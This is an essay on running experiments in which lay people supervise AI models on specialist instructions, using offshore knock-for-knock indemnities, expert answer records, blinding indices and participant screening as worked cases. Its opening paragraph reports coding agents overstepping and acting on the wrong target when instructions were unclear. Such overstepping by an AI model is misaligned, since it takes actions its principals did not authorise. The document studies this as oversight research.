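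*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) comes closest to a test in a specialist field. It uses 69 families of software operations tasks, based on real incidents, and varies how clearly the instruction states the intent and the target while keeping the correct, safe action the same. Across five widely used agent set-ups, agents systematically overstepped when instructions were unclear, and an unclear target was the main reason they acted on the wrong thing. However, the unclear instructions left information out, unlike "List the patient's negative findings", which contains everything another doctor needs.

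Researchers therefore have to measure headroom on their own items, with the model they plan to use. They could run each instruction ten times and keep it if the model misreads it in at least four runs but succeeds when they spell out the meaning. Some items will meet this threshold by chance, so the researchers should measure the model's starting score again on fresh runs. They should also choose a model version that will stay available and unchanged, because an update during the experiment could remove the headroom.

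Contracts and medical notes are good sources of items because they use everyday words in settled technical senses and provide short texts that a specialist can check in minutes.

### "Make the indemnity mutual"

Suppose an operator, the company that runs an oil field, hires a contractor to drill from its offshore platform. The draft contract has a one-way indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The contractor must pay for losses its own negligence causes the operator. The contractor's lawyer writes, "Make the indemnity mutual."

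Most people would add the same promise in the other direction, so that each side pays for the harm it causes. This would usually be right in ordinary business contracts. UpCounsel, a legal services website, says that in a mutual indemnity both sides take on obligations, usually for risks created by their own conduct. A lay person might even add only one sentence. Security Sales & Integration's *Is Mutual Indemnity a Solution?* (2026) gives an example that makes a one-way indemnity "fully reciprocal and binding both parties equally", though its columnist advises alarm companies against this solution.

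In the oil industry, a mutual indemnity usually works differently. Evans explains in *Reciprocal indemnification agreements in the oil industry* that reciprocal or mutual indemnities there are often called "knock for knock". Each party takes responsibility for injury to its own employees and damage to its own property, whoever was at fault. If a contractor's injured employee sues the operator, the contractor has to cover the claim even if the operator caused the accident. Each side can then insure its own people and equipment without arguing about blame. Kangisser and Grewal (2026) confirm in *When "Skin in the Game" Meets Uninsurable Risk* that this arrangement remains central to offshore contracts.

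The two drafts can look equally balanced, but they give opposite results in some accidents.

| Accident | Who pays under the lay reading | Who pays under knock for knock |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's crane driver injures the contractor's deckhand | Operator | Contractor |
| The contractor's crew negligently damages the operator's platform | Contractor | Operator |
| The operator's crane driver injures the operator's own engineer | Operator | Operator |

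A supervisor could notice from the contract that the work is offshore drilling and ask whether "mutual indemnity" has a special meaning in that field. She could also ask the model who would pay after a particular accident. If she happened to choose the engineer's injury, she would learn nothing, because both drafts give the same answer.

Reading the lay draft on its own would not help her, because it contains no visible mistake. The correct draft might alarm her. *You Break It; I Buy It. The Curious Case of Knock-for-Knock Indemnities* (2018) calls the arrangement "seemingly counter-intuitive", and a supervisor who reads that a company must pay for an injury the other side caused may tell the model to fix it.

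A specialist would first check whether payment depends on one side's negligence or is owed for injury to a party's own people regardless of fault. She would then check whether a court would enforce the clause. A LexisNexis (2022) guide to these clauses explains that, under English law, courts presume a party did not mean to give up its ordinary legal rights unless the contract clearly says so. A clause meant to apply despite negligence should therefore mention negligence in every part where it matters. The specialist would also check whether each side's promise covers its subcontractors as well as its employees.

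In Texas, she would also look for insurance. Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a promise in an oil-well contract to cover the other side for its own negligence is generally void unless the parties agree in writing to support it with liability insurance. In *Ken Petroleum Corporation v. Questor Drilling*, the Texas Supreme Court held that mutual indemnities remain valid when the two sides agree to carry different amounts of insurance, but only up to the limits that apply equally to both. If one side agreed to carry $5 million and the other $1 million, each could enforce the promise only up to $1 million. The item must therefore state which law governs the contract. A model that chooses knock for knock but omits the insurance has interpreted the instruction correctly but drafted the clause badly. The spelled-out version should catch this kind of failure beforehand.

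Whether the instruction is a divergent item also depends on the accompanying draft. If the contractor had already promised to cover injuries to its own employees regardless of fault, adding the matching promise from the operator would produce knock for knock, and the lay reading would be correct. But if the contractor had promised to cover all the operator's losses from any cause, mirroring that promise would make each side owe the other for the same accident. Law Insider's *Rediscover the Risk Shifting Power of Indemnity Clauses* warns that broad clauses can have absurd results, especially when mutual.

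The legal sources establish what the industry means by a mutual indemnity, but not that every oil lawyer would read this instruction the same way when given a fault-based draft. The documents should therefore include a fair clue to the intended meaning, such as an insurance schedule in which each company covers its own people and equipment. The intended answer should also leave out preferences the documents don't reveal. For example, Kangisser and Grewal report that operators increasingly ask for exceptions when a contractor has been grossly negligent, and criticise the practice. A lawyer may have firm views on those exceptions, but the instruction "make the indemnity mutual" doesn't include them.

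### What form the answer should take

A choice between two readings is the easiest result to score because it has a single right answer. The supervisor sees "each side pays for the harm it causes" and "each side pays for its own losses", and picks the one the lawyer meant. But a supervisor who guesses will be right half the time, and the second option reveals the reading that the supervisor was meant to notice.

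The model can produce the list of readings instead. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, note that models often commit to one reading without saying so. They trained a small model to list several readings, each with its own answer, rewarding it for covering all the valid answers to an ambiguous question and penalising it for inventing alternatives to a clear one. Such a list would help supervisors notice a second meaning, and it is a legitimate aid as long as the model writes it without access to the intended answer. But if the model leaves out the specialist reading, a supervisor who trusts the list may be more confident in a wrong reading.

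With a checklist, the supervisor submits finished work and experts mark which requirements it meets. This suits a contract clause, which can be right in some ways and wrong in others. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* scores clauses on nine dimensions, including risk allocation, completeness and fit with the scenario. But an average over such a list can hide a misreading. A clause that follows the lay reading might name both companies, cover their subcontractors, mention negligence, require insurance and meet eight of ten requirements, yet make the wrong party responsible for the deckhand's injury. Hong and colleagues make the same point about their own scores, saying they would have rejected or sent back work that met 65 per cent of the requirements.

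Free-text judgement lets experts respond to drafts that nobody anticipated, such as one that combines the two readings. But it also mixes judgements about meaning with judgements about other qualities. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), one lawyer's description of reviewing model answers includes checking that the output meets the client's needs, checking citations, removing jargon and making the formatting consistent. Two experts could mark the same draft differently because one cares more about formatting.

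For an experiment on intent, supervisors should submit the finished clause and a sentence in their own words saying what they think the lawyer wanted. Experts can then answer one decisive question about the clause, such as who pays for the deckhand's injury, and score the drafting separately with a short checklist. If the clause gives the wrong answer to that question, it should fail whatever its checklist score. Experts need to write comments only when the clause gives no clear answer.

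## Recruiting the experts, fixing the intended answers and blinding the scoring

Asking who pays for the deckhand's injury is a good test of a clause only if the experts have recorded the right answer. Specialists who write test questions make more mistakes than one might expect, and they often disagree with one another. Researchers therefore need to choose their experts carefully, check the intended answers before relying on them, and keep the scorers from knowing whose work they are judging.

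### People who practise in the exact field

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals to write and grade the work tasks. Candidates needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Those hired averaged 14 years' experience.

An occupation is too broad a category for recruiting experts to a study of intent, because conventions differ between branches of the same profession. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to answer US medical exam questions. The clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, but each agreed with the official answer only 51 to 59 per cent of the time. Most of them worked in Britain, and the team suggests that differences between British and American practice may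 explain some of the mismatch. The questions were also unusually hard, since the team had mostly picked ones that GPT-4 got wrong.

For the drilling contract, researchers would need lawyers who negotiate offshore contracts under the same governing law. Recent work in the field and a short trial on instructions whose meaning is already settled there are better evidence of this expertise than a degree or licence. The experts should also come from several employers, because colleagues share habits that an outsider could not learn from an instruction's wording.

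### GPQA as a precedent

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a useful model because its makers wanted questions that specialists could answer and outsiders could not. Experts who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote the questions and explained the answers. A second expert in the same field tried each question and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer the question with full web access. Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the outsiders answered incorrectly.

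The experts chose the writer's answer 65 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they later recognised. The outsiders chose it 34 per cent of the time, although they spent more than half an hour on each question. The strictest selection, GPQA Diamond, kept 198 of the original 546 questions. Each had to have correct answers from both experts, or from one if the other had made a clear mistake. The project paid experts almost $100 an hour and cost about $120,000, or roughly $220 for each original question.

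An intent study could pay the author of an instruction in a similar way, with one bonus when other experts recover her meaning and another when lay readers miss it. If the study offered only the first bonus, she would earn the most by writing instructions that nobody could misread.

The experts who try to recover the meaning should earn their bonus for matching the author's hidden record, not one another's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of a person labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx. If she is paid for matching other people's labels and doubts that they will recognise the species, she does better to write "lynx". An expert paid this way would have the same reason to leave a fine point of usage out of her answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out that participants could also agree to give identical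 answers and collect the full payment.

### Authors, a recovery panel and scorers

The experts have three jobs, and a different group should do each. Authors write the instructions and record what they meant. Members of a recovery panel then independently work out what the author wanted, using only the instruction and the accompanying documents, which are all the supervisors will see. Finally, scorers compare the supervisors' results with the record.

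The panel is needed to tell whether an instruction tests supervision or the ability to guess what its author meant. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions. One question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions it used for the spins. The choice changes the answer by a factor of four. The question's author presumably had one convention in mind, but a physicist who used the other would have lost the mark despite doing competent work.

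Panel members should write the meaning in their own words and give their reasons. If they only chose between two readings, two members who were guessing would both match the author one time in four, and three would all match one time in eight. The reasons help to identify an expert who reached the right reading through faulty logic.

Authors should not score their own items, because a draft may remind them of a wish they never recorded. Panel members are also poor scorers of items they worked on, since they may want to defend their own reading.

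### How often experts record the wrong answer

Later checks of expert-written questions show how much an independent panel could matter. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine three question sets that specialists wrote to test AI models. Recchia and colleagues had new experts, most with doctorates, recheck GPQA Diamond.

| Question set | Questions covered | Judged faulty or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
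| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7 (4%) |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 (38%) |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | at least 86 (43%) |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 (60%) |

GPQA Diamond probably did well because its makers had already removed the questions that experts disagreed on. But the comparison is rough, because Recchia and colleagues' experts read a worked solution before giving their verdict, which makes a mistake easier to miss, and only one reviewer checked each question in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark.

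The figure for Humanity's Last Exam is a minimum, because the physicists looked only at the 98 questions that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of those failures to the question or its official answer, eight to the model and four to grading errors.

An intent experiment also keeps the items that a model gets wrong, so it will collect faulty items in the same way. Suppose authors write 100 instructions, each with two possible readings, and record the wrong reading as the intended one for 10 of them. The model misreads 20 of the 90 sound items. It reads 8 of the 10 faulty items correctly, but the researchers score these as misreadings because they don't match the recorded answers. Of the 28 apparent failures they keep, 8 are faulty, which is 29 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the original set.

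A fresh expert should therefore check the items that survive selection, mixed with rejected ones so that she cannot infer that the model disagreed with the record. Statistical signals can help direct her to suspicious items, as in the method described in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). In a well-known set of school mathematics problems, that method led the expert to 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. Many of the faulty answer keys in that set were based on a misreading of "constant rate" that treated percentage growth as linear.

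### When the author and the panel disagree

Suppose the doctor records that she wanted only the negative findings about the heart, but all three panel members expect the full list. The panel has shown that her words did not convey what she wanted. The researchers should first ask her to restate her meaning, without telling her what the panel wrote, in case she recorded it wrongly. If she gives the same answer, they can add a clue to the documents and try the item on new experts, or drop it.

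Experimenters should not replace the instruction writer's answer with the panel's and still call it her intent. *iSarcasm* (2019) shows how much a consensus can differ from what authors mean. People labelled their own tweets as sarcastic or not, and three readers then judged each one. The majority verdict missed 30 per cent of the intended sarcasm, and 45 per cent of the tweets it judged sarcastic were not meant to be.

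Professional conventions should be easier to infer than a stranger's tone if the text contains the necessary clues. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), readers' emotion labels matched the authors' own more often when posts expressed the emotions explicitly than when clear cues were missing. Most of the author labels that looked spurious were among the mismatches, so an author's own record can be wrong.

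When the instruction comes from a third party whom nobody can ask, the panel's consensus is the best available answer. But careful discussion won't settle every disagreement. For FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues asked two experienced speakers of Lojban, an artificial language, to review 48 questions about its grammar. One objected to 18, arguing that neither of the possible answers was grammatical. The other replied that Lojban speakers themselves disagree about whether breaking the rule in question makes a sentence ungrammatical. The team kept the questions but flagged them so that other researchers could decide whether to use them.

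Researchers could instead accept both readings as correct, but the item would test nothing if one of them was the lay reading. They could also weight each reading by the share of experts who favour it. If three of four experts favour one reading, it earns 0.75 of a point and the other earns 0.25. A supervisor who always finds the majority reading then cannot score above 0.75 on such items, and the analysis has to allow for this lower maximum.

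Dropping contested items from the main analysis is simpler and suits a first experiment. The researchers should set the rule for dropping items before they see any results and report how many items it removed. But the remaining instructions will have unusually settled meanings, so the findings may not extend to more ambiguous ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two experts who agree on 85 per cent of items may sound reliable, but they would agree on many items by luck. Suppose the study mixes divergent items with ordinary ones, and each expert chooses the technical reading 66 per cent of the time and the everyday reading otherwise. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.55 of the items. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the experts achieve:

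kappa = (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. In *iSarcasm*, the tweets' authors and the majority of readers agreed on 83 per cent of 459 tweets. But most of the tweets were not sarcastic, so chance alone would have produced 66 per cent agreement, and kappa was only 0.51.

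Kappa can also mislead in the other direction when nearly every answer is the same. If two experts each choose the technical reading for 95 per cent of items, and their few exceptions never coincide, they agree 90 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. A study with only divergent items could have this problem, which is a good reason to include ordinary instructions and to report raw agreement as well.

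Agreement of 85 per cent would be good by the standard of similar work. GDPval's graders agreed 71 per cent of the time when comparing pieces of work. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers also agreed 71 per cent of the time on whether the question, the grading or the model was at fault, and a third review settled the disagreements.

### What wrong answers do to the scores

Mistakes in the record limit how well anyone can appear to do. Suppose each item has two possible readings, the record is right for 90 per cent of items, and its errors are unrelated to the supervisors' errors. A supervisor earns a point when she and the record are both right, and also when both are wrong, because they must then have chosen the same wrong reading. If her true accuracy is *a*, her apparent accuracy is

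0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*

| True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 0% | 10% |

A perfect supervisor appears to get one item in ten wrong, and a true difference of 20 points between two methods shrinks to 16. Comparisons based on ratios are less distorted. If unaided lay people are truly right 20 per cent of the time, supervised lay people 50 per cent and expert supervisors 80 per cent, the method closes half the gap between unaided lay people and experts. The apparent scores are 26, 50 and 74 per cent, which give the same fraction.

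These results depend on the errors being unrelated. Suppose a supervisor is right on 90 of 100 items and is scored against a record that is also right on 90. Her score under the formula is 82, but she would score 100 if she and the record were wrong on the same 10 items, and 80 if they were wrong on different ones. Shared errors are quite likely in a study of intent, since a hurried expert and a lay supervisor can both fall back on the everyday meaning of a word. They are even more likely if the expert asked a model for help.

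### Experts who use AI to draft their answers

Many professionals now draft with AI, and studies of this kind often permit it. Ansari and colleagues let the reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. Reviewers of the other question sets saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have increased their agreement with one another. In FindTheFlaws, a version of GPT-4 turned GPQA's explanations into step-by-step solutions for experts to check. The experts revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 solutions and accepted most of the others without changes.

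A high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were good or that they swayed the experts. A heart-scan trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), gives some reason to suspect the second. Cardiologists received a first estimate, made by either AI or a sonographer, of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Their final figures differed from the AI's estimate by 2.8 percentage points on average and from the sonographer's by 3.8. They differed more from another cardiologist's earlier reading of the same scans, by 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the sonographer group. He, Kwan and colleagues see this as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

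In an intent experiment, anchoring would hide the error under study. Suppose the doctor asks a model to write up what "negative findings" means in her instruction, the model defines it as worrying results, and she approves the text without reading it closely. Every supervisor who accepts the same misreading from the model then gets full marks.

Authors should therefore write both the instruction and the intended answer without AI, and panel members and scorers should work without it too. A ban is hard to enforce remotely, but researchers can make it easier to follow by paying authors for their time and telling them that rough notes are fine. They can also hold a short call in which each author explains a few of her answers aloud. If researchers want a model to look for mistakes in the record, they should tell the author only which items to reconsider, without showing her how the model interpreted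 them.

Ansari and colleagues also asked reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark to outline their own approach to a problem before reading the official solution. This precaution takes little effort, and anyone who checks an intended answer can do the same by writing down her own interpretation of the instruction first.

### Locking the answers before any output exists

People's standards shift as they read a model's outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants wrote criteria for grading model outputs and then changed them while grading. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model did. Two participants who had wanted every extracted name to be a proper noun decided, after seeing the results, that it was enough for most of them to be. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar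 changes among domain experts and leaves open whether they were real improvements or just reactions to the outputs the experts had seen.

Such changes can be useful to somebody building a product. But an intended answer records what the author meant when she wrote the instruction, and a later draft can only change how she remembers that. If she sees a neat list of worrying results, she may start to think the list would have been acceptable.

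The participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* also had trouble stating their criteria until they had graded some outputs. Authors and scorers can first grade outputs for practice instructions that the study will not use. They can then settle the wording of the decisive questions and the drafting checklist before anyone generates outputs for the real items.

Once the panel has finished and the disputes are over, the researchers should save the record with a date and a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and give the code to someone outside the team. They should run the model on the items only after that, including the repeated runs that show whether it misreads an instruction often enough for the item to be worth keeping. After those runs, they may drop items under a rule they have already written down, but they may not edit the answers. If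 they find an error later, they can report the results for both the original and the corrected record.

### What the scorers must not know

Scorers need the instruction, the documents and the intended answer. They should not know whether a lay person or an expert supervised the work, which model produced it, how confident the supervisor was, or what result the researchers expect. The recruitment notice can say that people prepared the drafts in several ways.

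The best evidence that blinding assessors matters comes from medical trials. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that it made a negligible difference across objective and subjective outcomes combined. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, however, one of the studies it reviewed found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by about 36 per cent in the treatment's favour. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, drew on trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors and concluded with moderate certainty that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits.

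The risk is therefore greatest where scoring involves judgement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may differ. Deciding who pays under a well-written clause is close to a crisp task, but judging the quality of the drafting is a fuzzy one.

A model's reputation may also affect scoring. Partway through the medical work for FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69 to 58 per cent, while agreement among the rest of the group stayed at about 54 per cent. The later questions were different, so the warning may not fully explain the drop.

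Hiding the labels does not blind graders if they can recognise the source from the style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names, but they acknowledge that graders could still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned itself by name. In an intent experiment, style can also reveal who supervised the answer, since a lay person may have asked for plain English and definitions, whereas a lawyer would leave in the usual abbreviations.

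He and colleagues dealt with this by making the two kinds of work look alike. Their AI could trace every heartbeat in a scan, but they showed the cardiologists its tracing of only one, as a busy sonographer would provide. Similarly, researchers can have all supervisors submit their clause in one template, and can strip out comments, conversation and formatting before scoring. Having a model rewrite the clauses in a neutral style would hide more, but it might also repair a misreading or introduce one.

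*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which explains the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, warns against using one code for each condition, because a scorer who works out which condition one "B" output came from then knows it for every "B". Each output should have its own code. The guidance also advises researchers to say exactly who was blinded and how. It cites a survey of 200 trials described as "double blind", in which the term covered 18 different combinations of people. The data analysts should be among those blinded and listed, because they could otherwise choose whichever analysis favours the method.

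Scorers should see all the conditions mixed together in every session, since their standards may change over weeks of work. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated the same control idea in two separate waves, and the researchers used the change in its rating to correct the other scores. Repeating a few drafts across sessions would allow the same correction here.

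### Testing whether the blinding held

Researchers can ask scorers to guess which condition produced each output, then calculate Bang's blinding index separately for each condition. The index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" answers counted in the total. A scorer with 60 right guesses and 40 wrong ones has an index of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A scorer with 30 right, 10 wrong and 60 "don't know" answers has the same index. Random guessing produces an index of 0, while 1 means every guess was right and −1 means every guess was wrong.

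Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 as a strict limit for acceptable blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but advise against relying heavily on either. With 100 independent guesses, an index of 0.20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.39, so the blinding could be anywhere from nearly perfect to fairly poor.

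In the heart-scan trial, cardiologists guessed after each scan whether the AI or a sonographer had assessed it first. For scans that the AI had assessed first, they were right 557 times, wrong 427 times and unsure 756 times, which gives a blinding index of 0.075. The index for scans that sonographers had assessed first was 0.088. The article by He and colleagues reports these two figures for the opposite groups, but both are well under 0.2.

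Bang's index can mislead when guessers favour one answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) discusses an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 treated patients and 36 of 45 sham patients thought they had received the real treatment. The two groups guessed almost alike, at 75 and 80 per cent, so the patients evidently could not tell the treatments apart. Yet Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, which looks like a failure of blinding. Petroff and colleagues propose using the difference between the two percentages, here −5 points, as the index. Researchers should report it next to Bang's.

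A harder problem is that scorers can guess who produced an output from its quality. CONSORT leaves tests of blinding out of its checklist for a similar reason. Suppose expert supervisors get 80 of 100 items right and lay supervisors get 40, and the outputs look identical in every other way. A scorer who guesses "expert" for every correct output and "lay" for every wrong one will correctly identify the source of 80 expert outputs and 60 lay outputs. Bang's index is then 0.6 for the expert condition and 0.2 for the lay one, even though no other information about the source has leaked.

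Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing the scorer's guesses among correct outputs only, and then among wrong ones. In this example, she guesses "expert" for every correct output, so her guesses don't differ between the experts' correct outputs and the lay people's. If she could instead tell them apart, she would be recognizing something in their style.

Scorers should guess an item's condition only after submitting their score for it, and ideally only in the last session, because asking them to guess reveals that there are conditions to detect. Petroff and colleagues recommend leaving out the "don't know" option, since how often people choose it depends heavily on how the question is asked. The option can also make Bang's index impossible to calculate for a scorer, as happened in *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, where one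 of the three assessors answered "don't know" every time. Another assessor had an index of 0.27 for the treated group, which was not apparent from the combined figure of 0.09.

Asking scorers what prompted each guess also helps, preferably in a pilot, while there is still time to change the template. If several scorers mention the same clue, such as definitions in brackets, the researchers can remove it from every output. If they discover the clue only during the main study, they can still remove it and have new scorers repeat the scoring.

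## Recruiting the supervisors and keeping the intended answers from them

If the supervisors already know what the instructions mean, or find out during the study, the results will look like good supervision however carefully researchers score them. Researchers need evidence that the people they recruit lack the specialist knowledge. They also need to keep the experts' answers from those people, the model and the team developing the method.

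### Checking that supervisors are lay people

Researchers can start by asking people about their background. In their biology study, Zhang and colleagues classed participants as novices based on self-reports. The ten who worked on the question-and-answer sets had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and communications, but one had a degree in sociology and kinesiology (the study of human movement) and another was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. Some participants in the study also had experience evaluating language models, which could make them better than most lay people at questioning one.

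In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) set stricter conditions for a study in which people answered medical questions with a model's help. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted nobody with a medical occupation. They excluded 83 of the 275 recruits for failing the screening or the attention checks, close to the third they had planned for. A retired nurse can still pass a question about occupation. For the drilling contract, researchers should also ask about work in insurance and shipping, because a clerk who handles offshore claims may know what "knock for knock" means without any legal training.

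A short test measures knowledge more directly. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a study in which 27 people took two quizzes before supervising a simulated robot. One checked that they understood the task and gave them feedback, while the other assessed their expertise without feedback. An intent study needs the same separation, because feedback on the expertise quiz would teach people the conventions they are not supposed to know.

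The test items should come from the same field as the main ones but use different conventions. People should say in their own words what they would deliver, and the researchers should mix in ordinary instructions so that the test doesn't reveal what they are studying. If the test includes ten divergent items and excludes anyone who gives the specialist meaning on four or more, a lay person who happens on that meaning one time in ten has about a 1 per cent chance of exclusion. A professional who knows 80 per cent of the conventions has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of passing. But somebody who knows 40 per cent of them passes 38 per cent of the time, so a test this short is much better at catching professionals than people with a little background.

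Neither check shows what a supervisor knows about the instructions she will work on, so she also has to attempt them without the model. Participants in *Confirmation bias* guessed the answers before talking to the model and did slightly but significantly better than chance, even though the questions were chosen to be obscure. Divergent items allow a clearer check, because a lay person should give the wrong reading nearly every time. If a supervisor writes down the specialist meaning before seeing any of the model's output, the item is not divergent for her, and the researchers should leave it out of her score, whichever condition she is in.

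### Writing the exclusion rule first

Bowman and colleagues dropped the strongest participant from each of their two groups of five. Unaided, one scored 84 per cent on MMLU, where the rest of the group averaged 57, and the other scored 89 per cent on QuALITY, where the rest averaged 49. Both also outscored the model's best automatic result. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but they judged from their other dealings with the two that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

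Dropping the participants who were too strong was reasonable, but the researchers already had everyone's assisted answers when they learned who those participants were, because the unaided questions came last. They describe no rule set in advance for whom to drop, so readers can't check whether the choice was made to improve the result, though nothing suggests it was.

Dropping the two people also lowered the average unaided score. With all five people included, it would have been 62.6 per cent instead of 57.2 on MMLU, and 56.7 per cent instead of 48.6 on QuALITY. If the assistant neither helped nor hurt the two who were dropped, including them would have cut the average gain from 18.2 to 14.6 points on MMLU and from 28.2 to 22.6 on QuALITY. These gains are large enough to remain after the change, but a gain of four or five points might have disappeared.

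Before recruiting anyone, the team could have written down a rule such as "exclude anyone whose unaided score beats the model's best automatic score", which would have removed the same two people. Applying the rule before assigning people to conditions is safer still, because an exclusion made then cannot favour one condition.

Rules for excluding people over low effort need more care. Recchia and colleagues preregistered theirs for their first study, excluding and replacing anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. The comprehension rule is harmless, because people answered those questions during the instructions. A minimum time is riskier in an intent study. A supervisor might take "negative findings" to mean bad news, see a list of worrying results and submit it within a minute. She has made the mistake that the experiment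 is meant to measure, and she may not have been lazy. Excluding her would make the method look better than it is.

A written rule stops researchers from choosing convenient exclusions, but the results still apply only to people who pass the screen. Bowman and colleagues call this selection effect in their own study "real but unavoidable". Researchers can reduce the problem by letting a few of the excluded people do the task and reporting their scores separately.

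Screening creates a second distortion. Some people qualify as non-experts because they had a bad day on the test, and they will do better next time with or without a model. Using the screening score as the unaided baseline would count that improvement as a benefit of supervision, so the baseline has to come from different items.

### Practice in another field

Supervisors need some practice, or their early results will mostly reflect how well they cope with a new interface. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned by seeing the correct answers to the test questions. The team planned to let people practise on a different task in follow-up work.

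Supervisors who will work on contracts could practise on statistics tasks. "List the significant differences between the two groups" sounds like a request for the big differences, but a statistician usually means those that are unlikely to be due to chance, however small. After submitting a list, the supervisor sees what the statistician wanted. She learns how to use the interface and look for a second meaning without being taught any contract law.

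Supervisors also learn from such practice that familiar words can mislead them. The experiment then measures whether they can work out a specialist's meaning once warned, but not whether they would have suspected one without the warning. Researchers who want to measure that should give some supervisors practice with ordinary instructions only.

The practice set should contain the same mix of divergent and ordinary instructions as the real set. If every practice item has a hidden meaning, supervisors will learn to pick the stranger reading. The model should also fail about as often in the practice field as it does on contracts. Jones and colleagues found that feedback on just five conversations changed how far people followed an assistant, so supervisors who practise where the model is nearly always right may trust it too much on contracts.

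### Answers and hints in the materials

Showing supervisors the correct answer after each item is the most obvious leak. Bowman and colleagues thought it did little harm in their study, because the questions were too varied for one answer to help with another. Specialist instructions are less varied. Once a supervisor learns that a mutual indemnity in an offshore contract means knock for knock, she can answer every later item on that convention without the model's help. Researchers should give no feedback until the study is over and show each supervisor each convention only once.

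If answers are leaking in this way, scores should rise during the session. Bowman and colleagues found a rise of only 0.7 per cent from the first half to the second. However, with eight people each giving 50 answers per half, chance alone can move the average by about six points in either direction, so the check could easily have missed a modest amount of learning, though it would have detected rapid learning.

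Documents given to participants can also hint at the answers. For a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper the task was based on. Access to models produced gains on every other set of tasks, but on this one people with models scored 53 per cent and people without them scored 58, a difference that could be due to chance. They suspect that providing the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to reading it. They also accidentally left part of the task out of the participants' instructions, so the scores warrant some caution.

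In an intent study, an expert who knows that lay people are supposed to misread her instruction may overcompensate. She might attach an email saying that each company will cover its own losses. If supervisors choose between two written readings, she might make the intended one longer and more carefully qualified. Experts should therefore write the documents as they would for a colleague. Someone who does not know which reading is intended should edit any answer options to the same length and style.

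### Staff who know the answers

Supervisors' questions can lead researchers to reveal the intended answers. Bowman and colleagues' participants each sent them several pages of questions and comments. If a supervisor asks whether "negative" just means bad here, any reply from a researcher who knows the answer could give it away. Even "Please use your own judgement" is a hint if the researcher answers other questions with a plain yes.

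Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work. The researchers who ran the sessions had access only to the answers for two public question sets, and they saw no results until data collection was over. A small team can do the same by hiring someone who has never seen the intended answers and having them handle the supervisors' messages. That person should reply in writing, keep a copy, and send any clarification to every supervisor. If supervisors who contacted staff about an item do better on it than those who didn't, the researchers should read the messages.

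### Items and answers on the web

Zhang and colleagues used code names for their question sets, but a few participants still found questions from the two public sets, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on Humanity's Last Exam. They continued with LAB-Bench because only a few of its questions were easy to find, and they asked participants not to look at the answers.

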